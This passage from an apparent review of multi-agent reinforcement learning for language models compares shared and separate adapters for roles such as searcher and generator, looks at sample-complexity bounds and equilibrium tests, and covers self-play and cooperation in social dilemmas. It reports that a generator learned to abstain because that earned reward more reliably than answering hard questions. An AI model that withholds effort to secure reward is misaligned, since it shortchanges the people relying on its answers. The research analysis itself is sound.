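In this problem, one role's update can dominate even if no other role's update opposes it, whereas in the gradient interference seen in small networks, agents' updates undo one another. The closest parallel in small networks is the landmark task with unequal groups, in which the largest group had the most influence on the shared weights.

### A searcher and a generator

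*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) studies question answering with two roles. A searcher queries Wikipedia up to four times, and a generator either answers from the documents it receives or abstains. Unlike the voters, the two roles have different rewards.

| Evidence | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
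|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Answers | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

This is a general-sum game. In the main experiments, one model played both roles, and its update added the two roles' losses, each based on that role's own reward. This update leaves out the effect of one role's actions on the other's reward, which is useful in this game because a searcher that also learned from the generator's reward would get credit for finding nothing whenever the generator abstained.

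Training can still approach a poor outcome of the game. A generator that is bad at answering gets reward more reliably by abstaining, and the searcher then gets no reward for finding good but difficult evidence. Park and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the generator accepts evidence up to some level of difficulty. Without extra training examples, it accepts only the easiest evidence at equilibrium. To counter this, they added irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence so that the generator practised on harder cases. When they removed these examples, average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 47.2% to 44.6%.

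In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues compared one shared adapter of rank 64 with two separate adapters of rank 32, which have about the same number of weights in total. Separate adapters raised average accuracy from 38.5% to 39.8% with a Qwen2.5 model and from 45.2% to 46.6% with a Qwen3 model. With each model, the shared adapter scored higher on one of the seven benchmarks. In the Qwen3 runs, the shared adapter was slightly better early in training, but the separate ones later overtook it. Park and colleagues suggest that the roles first learn from each other's data and then need to specialise.

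The difference in learning rates is another possible explanation. In the Qwen3 runs, the separate searcher learned at a fifth of the shared adapter's rate, and a higher rate often gives a faster start and a lower finish. Separation helped less than training more weights. A shared model with all its weights trained reached 42.3% and 47.2%, better than separate adapters on both models. Park and colleagues did not train two complete models, so it is unknown whether separation would still help when all the weights are trained.

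### How the results compare with those on small networks

A theoretical argument favours sharing because it leaves fewer weights to learn. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, derive upper limits on the number of training examples needed to come within ε of the best policy of a given form. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the limits are

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for one agent}, \qquad \frac{K^2\sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for } K \text{ agents with dependent subtasks}$$

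where *d* is the number of trainable weights. For independent subtasks, the sum and the factor *K*² disappear, and only the agent with the most weights counts. Suppose that a coder and a tester each have an adapter with 10 million weights, and that the tester's work depends on the coder's. The limit is then eight times as high as for one agent with a single such adapter. If the two roles used the same adapter, there would be 10 million weights to learn instead of 20 million, which would remove a factor of two.

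However, these limits measure the distance to the best policy of a given form, and the best shared policy may be worse than the best separate ones. They also assume that training finds the policy with the highest reward on its examples, so they don't account for how gradients combine. In Zeng and colleagues' runs, separate adapters learned faster in nearly every pair, even though they had more weights to train. Su and Wu's own test on school mathematics problems, with a model of 1.5 billion weights, agrees with the theory. One model learned more efficiently than two when the first role was to think and the second was to solve, and less efficiently when the task was a set of unrelated questions.

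As in the benchmarks with small networks, separation tends to help when roles do different work. But small networks usually learned faster when they shared weights, and the language models mostly did not. The rewards may explain much of this difference. A warehouse robot with its own network learned nothing from another robot's delivery. In Zeng and colleagues' workflows, every role receives the reward for every success, so separate adapters miss only the other roles' data. The models also start with enough skill to succeed sometimes, so they depend less on pooling rare successes. The language-model groups in these comparisons of shared and separate weights had at most five agents, whereas sharing helped the warehouse robots most when there were 16.

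### Whether the trained roles are in equilibrium

The direct test for an equilibrium is to train one role further while the others stay fixed, and none of the three comparisons of shared and separate weights included it. The closest was a test by Zeng and colleagues, who replaced the evaluator in the revision workflow with fixed rules and kept the generator unchanged. Both roles have the same reward, so higher accuracy with a fixed rule would mean that the evaluator was not playing its best response.

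| What decides whether to retry | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained evaluator | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| Retry if the answer was cut off, and keep the evaluator's comments | 57.9 | 74.7 |
| Retry if the answer was cut off, without an evaluator | 60.4 | 74.9 |
| Always accept the first answer | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| Always ask for three attempts | 58.3 | 75.6 |

These results are for separate adapters. None of the four rules beat the trained evaluator by more than the noise, so there is no sign of a profitable deviation among them. A better rule might still exist, and there was no comparable test of the generator.

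The table also indicates how the two roles learned to divide the work when they had separate adapters and each attempt was limited to 5,120 tokens. By the end of training at 4 billion weights, 60% of the generator's first attempts hit this limit, and 98% of those that finished were correct. The evaluator sent the unfinished ones back, and the generator completed many of them on a later attempt. A shared model learned much less of this division of labour, and revisions raised its accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 35 for separate adapters. But a model trained alone scored 76.3% with a single answer of up to 15,360 tokens, so much of the benefit of specialising in this workflow came from getting around the length limit.

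One model can play both sides of a zero-sum game. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a model this way on two-player language games. Its gains in reasoning carry over to other tasks and continue under self-play, whereas training against a fixed opponent fails. However, better reasoning doesn't show that the model is hard to beat. Self-play can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and might still improve general skills.

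Training each player on its own reward is riskier when the players' interests partly conflict. Piche and colleagues found that models playing against themselves drifted into mutual defection. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models they trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with players that always cooperate and defected against players that always defect. A player must respond this way to keep others from exploiting it. But two fixed opponents are a narrow test, and a player trained to exploit the models could find weaknesses that these opponents do not.

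More recent models may not need training to reach the uncooperative outcome. In *CoopEval* (2026), which evaluates current language models in social dilemmas, all the models always defected when the games had no added mechanism to support cooperation. Piche and colleagues' models, by contrast, began with rewards above the level for mutual defection. Mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player changed the behaviour of the models in *CoopEval*, but some worked far better than others. *CoopEval* does not train a shared policy, so it does not show whether cooperation under these mechanisms would survive training on each player's own reward.
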